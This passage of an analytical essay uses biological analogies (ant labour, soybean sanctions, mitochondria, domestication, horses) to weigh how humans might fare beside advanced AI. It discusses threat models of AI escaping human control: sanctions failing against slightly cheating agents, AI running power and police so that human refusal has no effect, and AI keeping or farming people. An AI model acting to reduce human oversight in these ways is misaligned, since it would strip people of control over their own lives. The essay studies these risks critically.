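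She also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. She guesses, from how fast meat ants strip a carcass, that such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor every day for about $5, far less than a human cleaner would charge. The obstacle is that people cannot explain the job to the ants or make a promise the ants would understand. AI systems and people would not face this obstacle because they can talk to each other.

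Grace is right that the comparison with ants assumes too much. She also admits that the comparison is limited mainly because ants can do things people cannot, while AI systems might eventually do everything people can. She expects people to remain useful for some specialised tasks for a while. Even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, and she suggests people would gladly leave a plate of honey in the garden if the ants in their kitchen would agree to move out.

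In nature, however, partners trade without any language. Soybeans, for example, reduce the oxygen supply to root bacteria that fix too little nitrogen, so those bacteria reproduce less. A shared language would not guarantee ants a good wage either. Many colonies would compete to clean each cafeteria, as the shadowbirds competed for the nest, and the wage would fall towards what a colony could earn by foraging. If a machine could clean the floor for $2 a day, the trade would end, because no colony could live on that. Economists' principle of comparative advantage holds that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain from trade, but the wage may still be too low to live on.

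There is also a limit to what a weaker species can get in return for moving out of the way, set by how hard it is to remove. A householder won't go to more trouble to get insects to leave than it would take to poison their nest. Humans could demand a lot for getting out of an AI lineage's way while they were hard to remove, but only a little once they were easy to remove.

Communication also makes coercion easier. People cannot threaten an ant colony into cleaning pipes, but slave owners forced work out of people who understood both the orders and the punishments. Besides a common language, trade requires that each side be able to refuse and survive. Ants can do this because they forage for themselves, but people who relied on AI systems for food and power could not.

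### Conditional mutualism

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) makes fewer assumptions about good behaviour. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people would rely on AI for prediction, memory, coordination and physical help, and AI systems would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and public acceptance. Chakraborty rejects the picture of AI as an obedient servant because modern systems learn and adapt, and because human instructions are often incomplete or contradictory. The relation is conditional because a mutualism can turn exploitative when one side shifts its burdens onto the other. Governance, which includes monitoring, staged releases, audits and the ability to undo a deployment, is meant to prevent that.

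Chakraborty builds this into a mathematical model. In its simulations, moderate governance leads to little domination, while too little or too much leads to more trouble. The model assumes that governance is stabilising, so it cannot show that people would remain able to govern. A soybean can sanction its bacteria because its own tissue controls the oxygen supply, which the bacteria cannot override.

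At present people are in the soybean's position. They own the data centres and power stations, and they can retrain a system, restrict it or switch it off. Their sanctions have the same weaknesses as the soybean's. An inspector may miss a system that cheats only slightly. A company that runs thousands of agents resembles a mixed nodule. A regulator that penalises the whole company also penalises its honest agents, and a dishonest agent may still do better than the honest ones.

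The items on Chakraborty's list also differ in how long they would protect people. AI systems would need data, energy and maintenance from people until machines could supply them. Legal permission and public acceptance would protect people only while they could enforce a refusal. If AI systems came to run the power stations, the inspections and the police, people could still refuse permission, but refusing would have no effect.

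Partner choice could help humans for as long as they have it. People can now switch between companies' AI systems, as choosy fish switch between cleaners, and this gives developers a reason to offer good service. Partner choice works less well if the rival systems are copies of one another or act together.

Billions of people would be offering similar services to far fewer AI lineages, which would put them in the position of the surplus shadowbirds. The table shows what people could gain by acting together. Two birds that both kept short tails would expect two offspring each instead of none. But either could do better by growing a long tail, so the agreement would need to be enforced. For humans, the enforcer could be a law that set a minimum price for their work or land. It could maintain that price only while AI systems had no cheaper substitute or could be stopped from using one.

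## Survival by becoming part of a larger organism

Endosymbiosis is an arrangement in which one organism lives inside another. Mitochondria, the small compartments in animal cells that use oxygen to release energy from food, descend from a bacterium that once lived on its own, and a cell cannot easily replace them. In a few cases of endosymbiosis, the two partners have become so dependent on each other that they reproduce as one, and the inner partner has lasted much longer than most species do.

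### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

According to *The Symbiosome*, a cell took in a bacterium from the group alphaproteobacteria between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago. The host belonged to the archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Nobody knows whether the host swallowed the bacterium as food or the bacterium invaded as a parasite. *MitoCOGs* treats it as firmly established that all mitochondria originated in that one event.

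Some biologists have doubted this because metamonads, a group of single-celled organisms, lack ordinary mitochondria and might have branched off before the bacterium arrived. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* reports that only about 0.5% of the group's protein families come from alphaproteobacteria. But the share is 16% among proteins in the small compartments that some metamonads have instead of mitochondria, which fits the view that those compartments are shrunken mitochondria.

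Once inside, the bacterium lost most of its genes. A bacterium in a pond needs genes for finding food and withstanding changes in its surroundings. Inside a cell, many of those genes were unnecessary, so mutations that broke them did no harm and could spread.

Other genes moved to the host's nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA. When a mitochondrion breaks open, some of its DNA can end up there. If the stray copy works and the cell delivers the resulting protein back to the mitochondrion, the original gene becomes unnecessary and can disappear. *Broad Distribution of TPI-GAPDH Fusion Proteins among Eukaryotes* notes that many of the relocated genes still encode proteins that go back to the mitochondrion. In 1990 Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured this movement in yeast and found that DNA escaped from the mitochondria to the nucleus in about one cell in 50,000 per generation. It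 moved the other way at least 100,000 times less often. A cell has many mitochondria and survives if one bursts, but it dies if its nucleus bursts.

The number of genes in the ancestor of mitochondria is hard to work out because living mitochondria differ so much, according to *Genetic Diversity in the mtDNA of Physarum polycephalum*. The ancestor's free-living relatives have from about 1,350 to more than 8,000 genes for proteins. A human mitochondrion has 13, plus 24 genes for RNA molecules that help to build those proteins. *The Symbiosome* gives a range of 8 to 13 genes for proteins, which covers yeast and people, but some single-celled organisms have kept more than 60, and the malaria parasite has kept three. The nucleus now holds the instructions for about 99% of the roughly 1,100 kinds of protein in human mitochondria.

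The two partners also came to reproduce together. A cell cannot build a mitochondrion from scratch, so it enlarges and divides the ones it has and shares them between its daughter cells. It also digests damaged mitochondria. A fertilised human egg destroys the sperm's mitochondria, so people inherit theirs from their mothers.

### *Buchnera* and the decay of small populations

The same process has gone less far in aphids. The sap they drink is poor in the amino acids that animals need to make proteins. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in special cells inside the aphid, makes the missing ones, and mothers pass it to their young before birth. Aphids that lose their *Buchnera* to antibiotics grow poorly and have few or no offspring, and *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids. The two are obligate partners, meaning that neither can survive without the other any longer. The partnership is at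 least 150 million years old.

The table compares *Buchnera* with a free-living relative, the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It also includes a marine relative of mitochondria and *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium that lives inside cicadas.

| Lineage | Where it lives | Genes for proteins |
|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | Guts, water and soil | about 4,300 |
| *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | Inside aphid cells | about 570 |
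| *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid | Inside aphid cells | about 360 |
| *Hodgkinia* | Inside cicada cells | about 170 |
| *Pelagibacter*, a relative of mitochondria | Open sea | about 1,350 |
| Human mitochondrion | Inside human cells | 13 |

*Buchnera* has kept the genes for making amino acids that the aphid cannot make, and has lost most of the genes for those that the aphid makes itself. Disuse explains that pattern, but *Buchnera* has also lost genes that would still be useful, including several for repairing DNA.

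The geneticist Hermann Muller described a likely cause in 1964. Consider N bacteria that never exchange genes. Each new cell picks up U harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces a cell's reproduction by a share *s*. The number of cells with no harmful mutations then settles at about

N × e^(−U/s)

If U is 0.1 and *s* is 2%, this is 0.67% of the population. In a population of a million, about 6,700 cells are free of harmful mutations. In a population of 1,000 there are about seven, and sooner or later all seven will die without dividing. The best cells left then carry one harmful mutation, and they can be lost in the same way. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet because it moves in only one direction.

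Free-living bacteria can reverse the damage by taking up DNA from relatives that still have a working gene. *Buchnera* rarely encounters such relatives because it spends its whole life among descendants of the few thousand cells that its aphid received from its mother. Selection among aphids slows the decay, since an aphid with very poor *Buchnera* leaves few young, but slight defects persist. In 2007 Helen Dunbar and colleagues traced some pea aphids' sensitivity to heat to a single missing letter in their *Buchnera*'s DNA. These aphids did well in cool conditions but had few or no offspring after spending a few hours at 35°C when young.

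### When the host changes partners

A host that depends on a decaying partner may decline with it or replace it. Cicadas also live on sap, and many of them rely on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which make different amino acids. *Origin of an Alternative Genetic Code* suggests that *Hodgkinia* infected an ancestor of the cicadas and that mothers have passed it on ever since. But Yu Matsuura and colleagues (2018) examined 24 species of Japanese cicadas and found *Sulcia* in all 24 and *Hodgkinia* in only nine. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead.

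The fungi are close relatives of *Ophiocordyceps*, a group of parasites that infect insects and, according to *Fungal Associates of Soft Scale Insects*, are best known for manipulating the behaviour of ants. Matsuura's team could still grow one cicada's fungus outside its host, which suggests that it had begun living in cicadas fairly recently. The fungus's genome contained the genes for making almost all amino acids, more than enough to replace what *Hodgkinia* had supplied.

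*Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* describes a similar split among six species, two with *Hodgkinia* and four with a fungus. In *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas*, the family tree of *Sulcia* generally matches that of the cicadas, as expected if mothers have passed it down from the beginning. The fungi's tree mostly does not match, so cicadas have probably acquired fungi several times. In some aphids, yeasts have replaced even *Buchnera*. *Unity Makes Strength* adds that replacements often come from groups that include pathogens of sap-feeding insects.

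A host lineage can lose even its mitochondria. The oxymonads, a branch of the metamonads, have neither mitochondria nor any visible remnant of them. Their ancestors seem to have acquired genes from other bacteria, and these genes did the one essential job for which the cells still needed mitochondria.

*Hodgkinia* was essential to cicadas for many millions of years, but in the species that took up a fungus, it died out and the cicadas survived. Being essential to a larger organism protects a weaker partner only while nothing else can do its job.

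### Whether the inner partner gains

Textbooks often present endosymbiosis as a mutualism. In 2014 Justine Garcia and Nicole Gerardo objected that researchers had seldom tested whether the microbe benefits. Most experiments remove the microbe and measure how the host suffers, while few measure whether the microbe does better inside a host than outside. In 2017 Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon went further, arguing that biologists should stop assuming mutual benefit and that in many lasting endosymbioses the host exploits the microbe.

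Christopher Lowe and colleagues (2016) made the missing comparison with *Paramecium bursaria* and the green algae that helped it coexist with its rivals. They grew the hosts and algae together and apart at several light levels. Hosts with algae did better than hosts without them in bright light, but worse in the dark. Algae living alone grew best in bright light, where each host contained the fewest algae. At every light level, the algae photosynthesised less efficiently inside hosts than outside. The team found no conditions in which both partners gained, and concluded that the host controlled the algae for its own benefit.

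Nobody can run this test on *Buchnera*, because it no longer survives outside aphids. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* treats losing the ability to live alone as a hallmark of interdependence. That loss is not evidence of a benefit, because a lineage can become dependent and end up worse off than its free-living ancestors.

The best argument that the inner partner benefits is its very long-term survival. Most bacterial lineages that lived two billion years ago have probably died out, while the ancestor of the mitochondria has descendants in nearly all animals, plants and fungi. But some of its free-living relatives have also done extremely well, such as *Pelagibacter* and its close kin, which are among the most numerous cells in the sea. The comparison also leaves out the bacteria that entered a host and were digested or later replaced.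 The evidence therefore supports the idea that an inner partner can last a very long time, but it is much weaker on whether entering a host improves a lineage's chances of survival.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could merge in a comparable way. In evolutionary theory, an individual is anything that natural selection can act on as a unit. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, when individuals combine into a new kind of individual, the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently, and some mechanism typically aligns their interests. Cells went through such a transition when they formed animals.

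In a passage reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread throughout society that does not replicate but learns from people, influences them and probably modifies its own code. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could supply reproduction and energy while the AI acted as the centre for information. In cells, the nucleus similarly holds the information and the mitochondria supply the energy. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes humans as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

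Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of humans and AI becoming parts of a new individual. AI systems already influence people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train the systems, which then influence people, and managing without them may become harder. These examples show influence and dependence, but writing and money had similar effects without becoming parts of a new individual, and humans and AI do not reproduce jointly.

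Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can at first make selection act on whole groups. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of one bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. Researchers put equal numbers of both into each of 60 small wells, where the mixtures looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half of the mixtures and took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others to start 60 new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest mixtures, both strains survived.

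The researchers' rule made each strain depend on the other for its future, though nothing inside the cells joined them. Rainey expects that with continued selection the strains would evolve ways to maintain the balance without the rule, and mathematical models support this. The experiment did not reach that stage.

For humans, a law could take the place of the researchers by requiring everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families in which the people and the devices did well together would then leave more descendants and pass on both their genes and the contents of their devices. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could insert algorithms into the devices to steer people towards the goals of those institutions.

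Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets this possibility beside two others:

- Persistent AI that does not reproduce. Developers keep retraining a system that lasts for generations and affects which people do well. The combination of people and AI has no offspring, so it falls short of a new individual. It would come closer if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular system.
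- AI lineages that copy themselves. They vary and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with humans. Their interests could conflict with people's, so the partnership would need sanctions or partner choice, like those between soybeans and their bacteria or reef fish and their cleaners.
- AI inherited from parents. The combination has offspring that resemble it, so selection can act on the two together. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

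*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) explains that Rainey sets out how to recognise such a transition but does not predict that one will happen.

### Lineages that escaped their makers

The ancestor of the mitochondria came from outside its host, whereas people made AI. Lineages that arise within an organism and then evolve independently are rare, and transmissible cancers are Rainey's clearest example. A cancer normally dies with the animal it began in, but a few have spread to other animals. One tumour that dogs catch by mating descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread another by biting each other, and it has killed most of the devils in many areas since the 1990s. Others infect clams and mussels.

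The dog tumour has also several times taken up mitochondria from the dogs it infected, probably because its own had deteriorated. It is an extreme case of lineage survival, since the original dog's cells are still multiplying on several continents, but only as a tumour.

These cancers show that a lineage can harm the organism it descends from. They are a poor guide to how often harm would follow, since developers copy AI systems largely because people find them useful, whereas tumours spread without anyone choosing to copy them. Rainey also describes a better outcome in microbes. Under some conditions, mutant cells that exploited a simple group came to found new groups, a role like that of eggs or sperm.

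His example from business is closer to present conditions. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge, and methods for training and decision-making, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit people and form a similar company. Markets would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would tend to choose, train and keep people who followed the AI's routines.

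### What would tie human reproduction to that of AI

An inherited AI system would share its users' interests only as far as it spread through their children. Let *v* be the share of its new copies that go to users' children, while the rest go to other people. Now suppose that a new variant reduces its users' number of children by a share *c*, perhaps by taking up their time, but spreads to other people faster by a share *h*. For each copy that the old version leaves, the variant leaves v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 + h), so it gains ground if

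(1 − v)h > vc

Suppose *c* is 10%. If 99% of copies went to users' children, the harmful variant would have to spread to other people almost 11 times as fast as the old version. If half of copies did, it would have to spread just over 10% faster, and if 1% did, about 0.1% faster. Today's AI systems are at the 1% end of this range, because a company can supply the same system to millions of unrelated people at once.

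What parents passed on would also have to last. If a company updated the system every month, and each update overwrote 1% of what it had learned from the family, about 5% would remain after 25 years. A law could forbid the updates, but the family would then have to use 25-year-old software.

Selection among families would be slow as well. If families with a well-matched AI system had 10% more children than others, and all their children inherited the match, those families would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to grow from 1% to half of the population. By then, developers would have changed the systems thousands of times.

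Rainey's companies could multiply much faster, but their reproduction would not depend on their workers having children. A cell gets its mitochondria only by inheritance, whereas a company hires people raised by others. The human population could fall by half while the companies multiplied, as long as enough people remained to fill the jobs. In this respect the workers would resemble the cicadas' fungi, which came from outside, and a company could replace its workers with machines as the cicadas replaced *Hodgkinia* with fungi.

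Only a strictly enforced rule of inheritance would tie human reproduction closely to AI reproduction. The present market ties them much more loosely, and people may come to depend on AI systems without those systems coming to depend on people's children.

### The hopeful reading

Some people see merging with AI as humanity's best chance, and one argument for it rules out the alternatives. Open conflict would end when one side won. Developers who kept a very capable system under strict orders would lose ground to rivals who allowed theirs more initiative. A system that could only give advice would be of little use unless people followed the advice, and then it would influence the world anyway. An AI that governed people without needing them could eventually discard them. The remaining option is a joint organism in which neither side can function alone, with mitochondria as evidence that such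 an arrangement can last.

Supporters would deliberately build in the dependence. No system could move money or launch a weapon without approval from several other systems under separate human supervision. Training would rely on regular feedback from many people, who could veto changes. Using several competing suppliers would make it harder for one system to coordinate everything.

These measures might be good precautions, but like legal permission they would protect people only while someone enforced them. A cell's dependence on its mitochondria needs no enforcement, because without them the cell usually lacks energy. The argument also undermines itself, because if strictly controlled systems lose to less restricted rivals, then systems that must wait for human approval should lose to those that need not wait. Anyone who thinks the partnership could survive that pressure has to explain why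 strict control could not.

Hochberg is hopeful for a different reason. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a change need not be threatening, since many of life's great transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable organisation. That is true of the whole organism, but its parts can still fare badly, as *Hodgkinia* did in the cicadas that replaced it, even though the cicadas flourished.

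### What humans would keep

A merger could preserve humanity in the first of the four senses of survival, the continuation of the lineage. Mitochondria have lasted well over a billion years, and few other routes offer comparable longevity. But most of the genes of their bacterial ancestor have been lost or have moved to the host cell's nucleus, so only a small remnant of the ancestor continues.

The number of humans would depend on how much work there was for people. A muscle cell makes more mitochondria when exercise raises its need for energy and breaks them down when the need falls. An organism made of humans and AI might likewise support billions of people or a few thousand. If it kept only a few thousand and split them into isolated groups, inbreeding and chance would damage their genes too. Sexual reproduction would weaken Muller's ratchet, but it would not prevent the loss of useful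 variants in a small population.

Control over reproduction is the kind of survival most at risk. In the first complex cells, the partner that became the nucleus took over regulation, and the one that became the mitochondrion supplied the energy. Rainey warns that humans could find themselves "relegated to an essential but subordinate role", because selection on the combined organism does not depend on which part made the other. The AI would be better placed to run the organism if it handled most of the information. In his boundary case, people may have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. They would already have lost control over their reproduction, even if their genes were intact.

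The comparison is least informative about whether people would live well, because mitochondria have no experiences. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single mind. People inside it could still have their own thoughts and feelings. Selection acting on the combination would favour their happiness only where it made the combination more successful, so it might favour contented people in some combinations and anxious, obedient people in others.

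People could become dependent on AI long before selection had changed their genes. Bacteria lose abilities over many generations as mutations accumulate, but a human skill disappears in one generation if nobody learns it. If AI systems ran the farms, the water supply and the hospitals for 40 years, most of the people who knew how to run them without AI would have retired or died. Governments could check for this dependence before it became irreversible by switching off the AI in one district's water supply for a week, with help standing by, to see whether residents could still keep it running.

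## Survival by being bred, kept or protected

Mitochondria reproduce when their cells do. People similarly control the reproduction of cattle, pigs and hens, feeding and protecting them and deciding which ones breed. This has made a few species extremely numerous. Some people expect advanced AI to keep humans in a similar way, and a few of them look forward to it.

### How a species becomes domestic

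The archaeologist Melinda Zeder's widely used definition, from *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), treats domestication as a mutualism that lasts for many generations. One organism takes on significant influence over the reproduction and care of another to get a more predictable supply of something it wants. The other gains an advantage over members of its species outside the relationship. An elephant that people caught in the wild and taught to haul logs is therefore tame but not domestic.

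Zeder also proposed three routes into domestication, which Larson (2014) uses to explain how animals could become domestic without anyone intending it. Some species, probably including the wolf and the wildcat, came to human settlements for food. Hunters who wanted a steadier supply of goats and cattle began to spare the breeding females, and later kept whole herds. Deliberate taming came last, when people who already knew what domestic animals could do set out to capture and breed donkeys and horses.

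People's reasons for keeping a species can change. According to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025), the wild ancestors of chickens began living alongside people when dry-land rice farming attracted them, but chickens did not become part of the human diet until more than 500 years later.

An animal can keep another species without understanding what it is doing. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a reef fish, the longfin damselfish, that tends gardens of algae for food. Swarms of tiny shrimp-like animals called mysids live above the gardens. The fish drives off the mysids' predators, and the mysids' waste fertilises the algae.

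Lord and her co-authors reject definitions of domestication that require both species to gain, because a net gain is hard to prove. Farming gave people more food, but also tooth decay, vitamin deficiencies and most likely measles, which came from a cattle virus. Lord's team would call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside surroundings that people create, which makes some house sparrows domestic.

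If AI systems were the keepers, Zeder's definition would require them to influence who had children. The other definition would be met if losing the practical skills discussed earlier left people unable to maintain their population without AI systems.

### The Russian fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to test whether breeding animals only for tameness would also produce other features that many domestic species share, such as patchy coats, floppy ears and curled tails. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first 40 years of the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

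Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it, then repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The team typically let only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. It did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so any change between generations should have been inherited.

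In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* puts these foxes, which the team called the elite, at 2% of that generation. Trut reports 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. By the twelfth generation, the foxes' resting levels of stress hormones had fallen to slightly more than half those of a control group, and they later halved again. White patches, floppy ears and curled tails appeared, though most of these traits stayed rare.

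Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders of Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Breeders there had kept foxes since the 1880s, and by the 1920s some of their animals were friendly, white-patched or floppy-eared. Belyaev's team had therefore made existing traits more common. White patches were more common in the selected foxes (12%) than in the unselected ones (1%), but ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both (0.23% and 0.17%). Both groups descended from so few animals that chance could explain even large differences, and nobody had shown that the tamer foxes were the ones with patches.

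Trut disputed this, telling Science News that more than 90% of the fur-farm foxes had shown strong fear or aggression (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*). *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics' criteria for a domestic trait were too strict. The disagreement is mostly about coats, ears and tails. Both sides accept that the selected foxes are tamer and inherit their tameness, so a keeper who controls breeding can change an animal's temperament quickly.

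Tameness did not make the foxes secure. The institute had paid most of its costs by selling the pelts of culled foxes, but that income nearly disappeared during Russia's economic crisis. The institute had 700 foxes in 1996. Two years later it could not afford to feed them or pay its staff, and it cut the herd to 100.

### The numbers

In 2018 the biologist Yinon Bar-On and two colleagues estimated that livestock made up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. In 2023 members of the same group published revised estimates of about 630 million tonnes for domestic mammals, 390 million for humans and 60 million for wild mammals, with two-thirds of the wild mammal mass in the sea. Dogs alone weighed about as much as all the wild mammals on land. The group later estimated that in 1850 wild mammals had weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined.

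Judged by number of descendants, domestication has been the best way for large mammals to survive in a world run by people, but few species had the chance. Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild mammals that people might have domesticated, and only 14 that they did. The rest grew too slowly, panicked too easily, attacked their handlers or would not breed in captivity. Belyaev's institute also tried to domesticate otters, but only eight of the 50 it caught contributed to the next generation.

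### What domestic animals lost

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was a much larger animal that lived across Europe, Asia and North Africa. *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* points out that wild forms of dogs, pigs and goats survive, while the aurochs died out in 1627. The last herd lived in a Polish royal forest, where gamekeepers protected it for the king. They counted 38 animals in 1564 and four in 1601. Domestic cattle grazed in the same forest and probably competed with the aurochs for food. The lineage now survives only in its domesticated branch, which numbers about 1.5 billion cattle.

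Domestic cattle have also lost control over their breeding. Artificial insemination lets one bull father hundreds of thousands of calves, so a vast herd can have very little genetic variety. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, which for unequal numbers of breeding males (M) and females (F) is

4MF / (M + F)

A herd of nine million cows and ten bulls would have an effective population size of about 40. It would lose about 1.25% of its inherited variation in each generation, as fast as a herd of 20 bulls and 20 cows. The figure of ten bulls is hypothetical, but estimates of the effective population size of Holsteins, the most common dairy breed, are generally around 100 or lower.

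Domestication also changed animals' bodies. In *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle*, Manning, Timpson and colleagues (2015) used more than 28,000 bone measurements to show that central European cattle lost about a third of their body mass between roughly 5600 and 1500 BC. They found some evidence that this happened because farmers were breeding from younger cows, which have smaller calves, to produce more meat.

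Studies disagree on how much domestication has shrunk animals' brains. Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021) reports that dairy cows' brains are on average 30.6% smaller than those of aurochs, a reduction twice as large as in fighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression. Older studies found that pigs had lost 30% to 40% of their brain size. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured 92 adult skulls and found that mainland pig breeds had brains 18% smaller than hunted wild boars, but the differences were not statistically significant when they compared each breed with the boars separately. Feral pigs in Australia, whose ancestors escaped or were set free up to two centuries ago, still had brains about 14% smaller than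 wild boars, perhaps because food and water are scarce there.

A smaller brain may do an animal little harm if people feed it and keep predators away. Farmed animals' living conditions are a stronger reason to doubt that domestication has been good for them. In 2014 Canadian researchers raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the older strain weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Meat chickens now grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and farmers usually slaughter them at about six weeks. Their parents have to live longer, so farmers keep them hungry to stop them becoming too heavy to breed. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks of the laying breeds every year because only the hens are worth raising. These problems result from breeding the birds to be more useful to their keepers.

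### The horse after the engine

In 1915 American farms had about 26 million horses and mules, roughly one for every four people. They ploughed, hauled and carried, and farmers used about a quarter of the country's cropland to feed them. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over nearly all of this work, and by 1960 about three million of the animals were left.

The decline averaged nearly 5% a year, about as fast as if owners had stopped replacing animals that grew old. Many owners did that, and others sold their horses to pet food factories. The heavy breeds suffered most. Percherons had been the most popular draught horses in the country, yet in 1954 American breeders registered only 85 new ones.

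Horses survived because some people wanted them for purposes other than work. In a 2017 survey, the horse industry counted about 7.2 million horses in the United States. Owners kept 3.1 million for recreation and about 1.2 million each for shows and for racing, while only half a million worked, for example on ranches or with the police. The total had fallen to about 6.6 million by 2023, or one for every 50 people. These counts are not strictly comparable with the older ones, which covered only farms, but horses are clearly far fewer than they were. The mix of breeds has also changed, because racing and riding favour light, fast horses over heavy draft breeds such as the Percheron.

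About 73,000 wild horses and burros roam federal land in the western United States. The law has protected them since 1971, but the government thinks the land can support only about 27,000. It rounds up some of the excess, and keeps roughly another 60,000 in pens and on rented pastures at public expense.

The history of horses is a partial guide to what could happen to people. A foal was born only if an owner paid to breed and feed its mother, so the number of horses followed demand. People don't need an employer's approval to have children. If machines took over human work, the population would fall in the same way only if people also lost access to food and land, or if someone else controlled whether they could have children.

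### Pets and protected animals

Americans keep about 90 million dogs and 74 million cats, mostly for company. The world has perhaps 700 million or more dogs, compared with about 250,000 wolves. But Lord and colleagues cite estimates that 76% to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. These dogs choose their own mates and live largely on what people throw away, so the species owes most of its numbers to discarded food rather than to being kept as pets.

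Owners control the pets they love. American owners have most of their dogs and cats neutered, and shelters still kill about 600,000 unwanted animals a year. Breeders have also reshaped dogs to suit human taste. Bulldogs would almost disappear within a generation without vets, because their large heads and narrow hips make natural birth difficult. A British survey found that vets had delivered more than 80% of bulldog litters by caesarean section.

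Protected wild animals keep more of their independence. Mountain gorillas live in two forest areas on the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 1981 researchers counted 254 in the larger area, the Virunga mountains, and by 2018 the two areas together held 1,063. The gorillas find their own food and choose their own mates, but rangers remove snares and vets treat their injuries. Tourists pay for much of this work, and a visit in Rwanda costs $1,500. Armed groups and poachers have killed more than 200 rangers in Virunga National Park over the past century.

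Hendrycks cited gorillas as animals whose survival depends on people, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of living under something more intelligent the "gorilla problem". The gorillas' recovery shows that a stronger species can protect a weaker one at some expense to itself, but it took dedicated staff, money from far away and governments willing to keep farmers out of the forest.

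Tens of millions of American bison lived on the plains in 1800, but hunters had reduced them to about 1,000 by 1889. There are now several hundred thousand, but ranchers raise most of them for meat, and only 20,000 to 30,000 live in herds managed for conservation. Even in Yellowstone National Park, which has about 5,000, officials limit the herd. When bison leave the park in winter, hunters shoot some and officials send others to slaughter, partly to protect cattle, which ranchers fear the bison will infect with a disease called brucellosis.

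### The claim that AI could keep people

In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he no longer feared being replaced by computers. He expected them to be clever enough to know they must preserve nature, including humans, and he thought they would look after people like family pets. A year later Elon Musk said he did not love the idea of being a house cat.

A more careful version of the hopeful view builds on the earlier argument that AI systems might preserve people for their present or future usefulness. Supporters argue that farming humans for this reason, though it sounds alarming, need not be a catastrophe, and that people might even flourish more than they could on their own. They give the example of the Bengal cat, which no longer has to spend energy looking for food.

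The Bengal cat is a poor guide to what humans would lose by being kept, because breeders created it by crossing domestic cats with wild leopard cats, and it never lived independently. Humans would give up self-government, and many would count that as a loss even if they were healthier and better fed. Aurochs are a closer parallel, since some became cattle and the rest died out. Being kept by AI could secure one of the four meanings of survival, the continuation of the human lineage, and perhaps a second, human numbers. Any arrangement resembling farming would end people's control over their own reproduction. Whether people lived well would depend entirely on what the keeper wanted from them.

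People are unlikely to be worth farming for physical work. An adult eats about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day and can deliver about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work, while an electric motor converts most of its energy into motion. Humans also grow slowly and resist capture, two traits that have kept other species from being farmed.

Another proposal is that an AI system might keep a small human population as a backup, in case a solar storm or a software fault disabled its machines. Critics reply that sealed and duplicated machines would be a more reliable backup than people, who might rebel. Making the people obedient and contented would reduce that risk, but it could destroy the ability to improvise that made them worth keeping. A backup also wouldn't require eight billion people. An AI system that valued human happiness for its own sake might decide that it could create more happiness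 by simulating minds.

### Which people a keeper would breed

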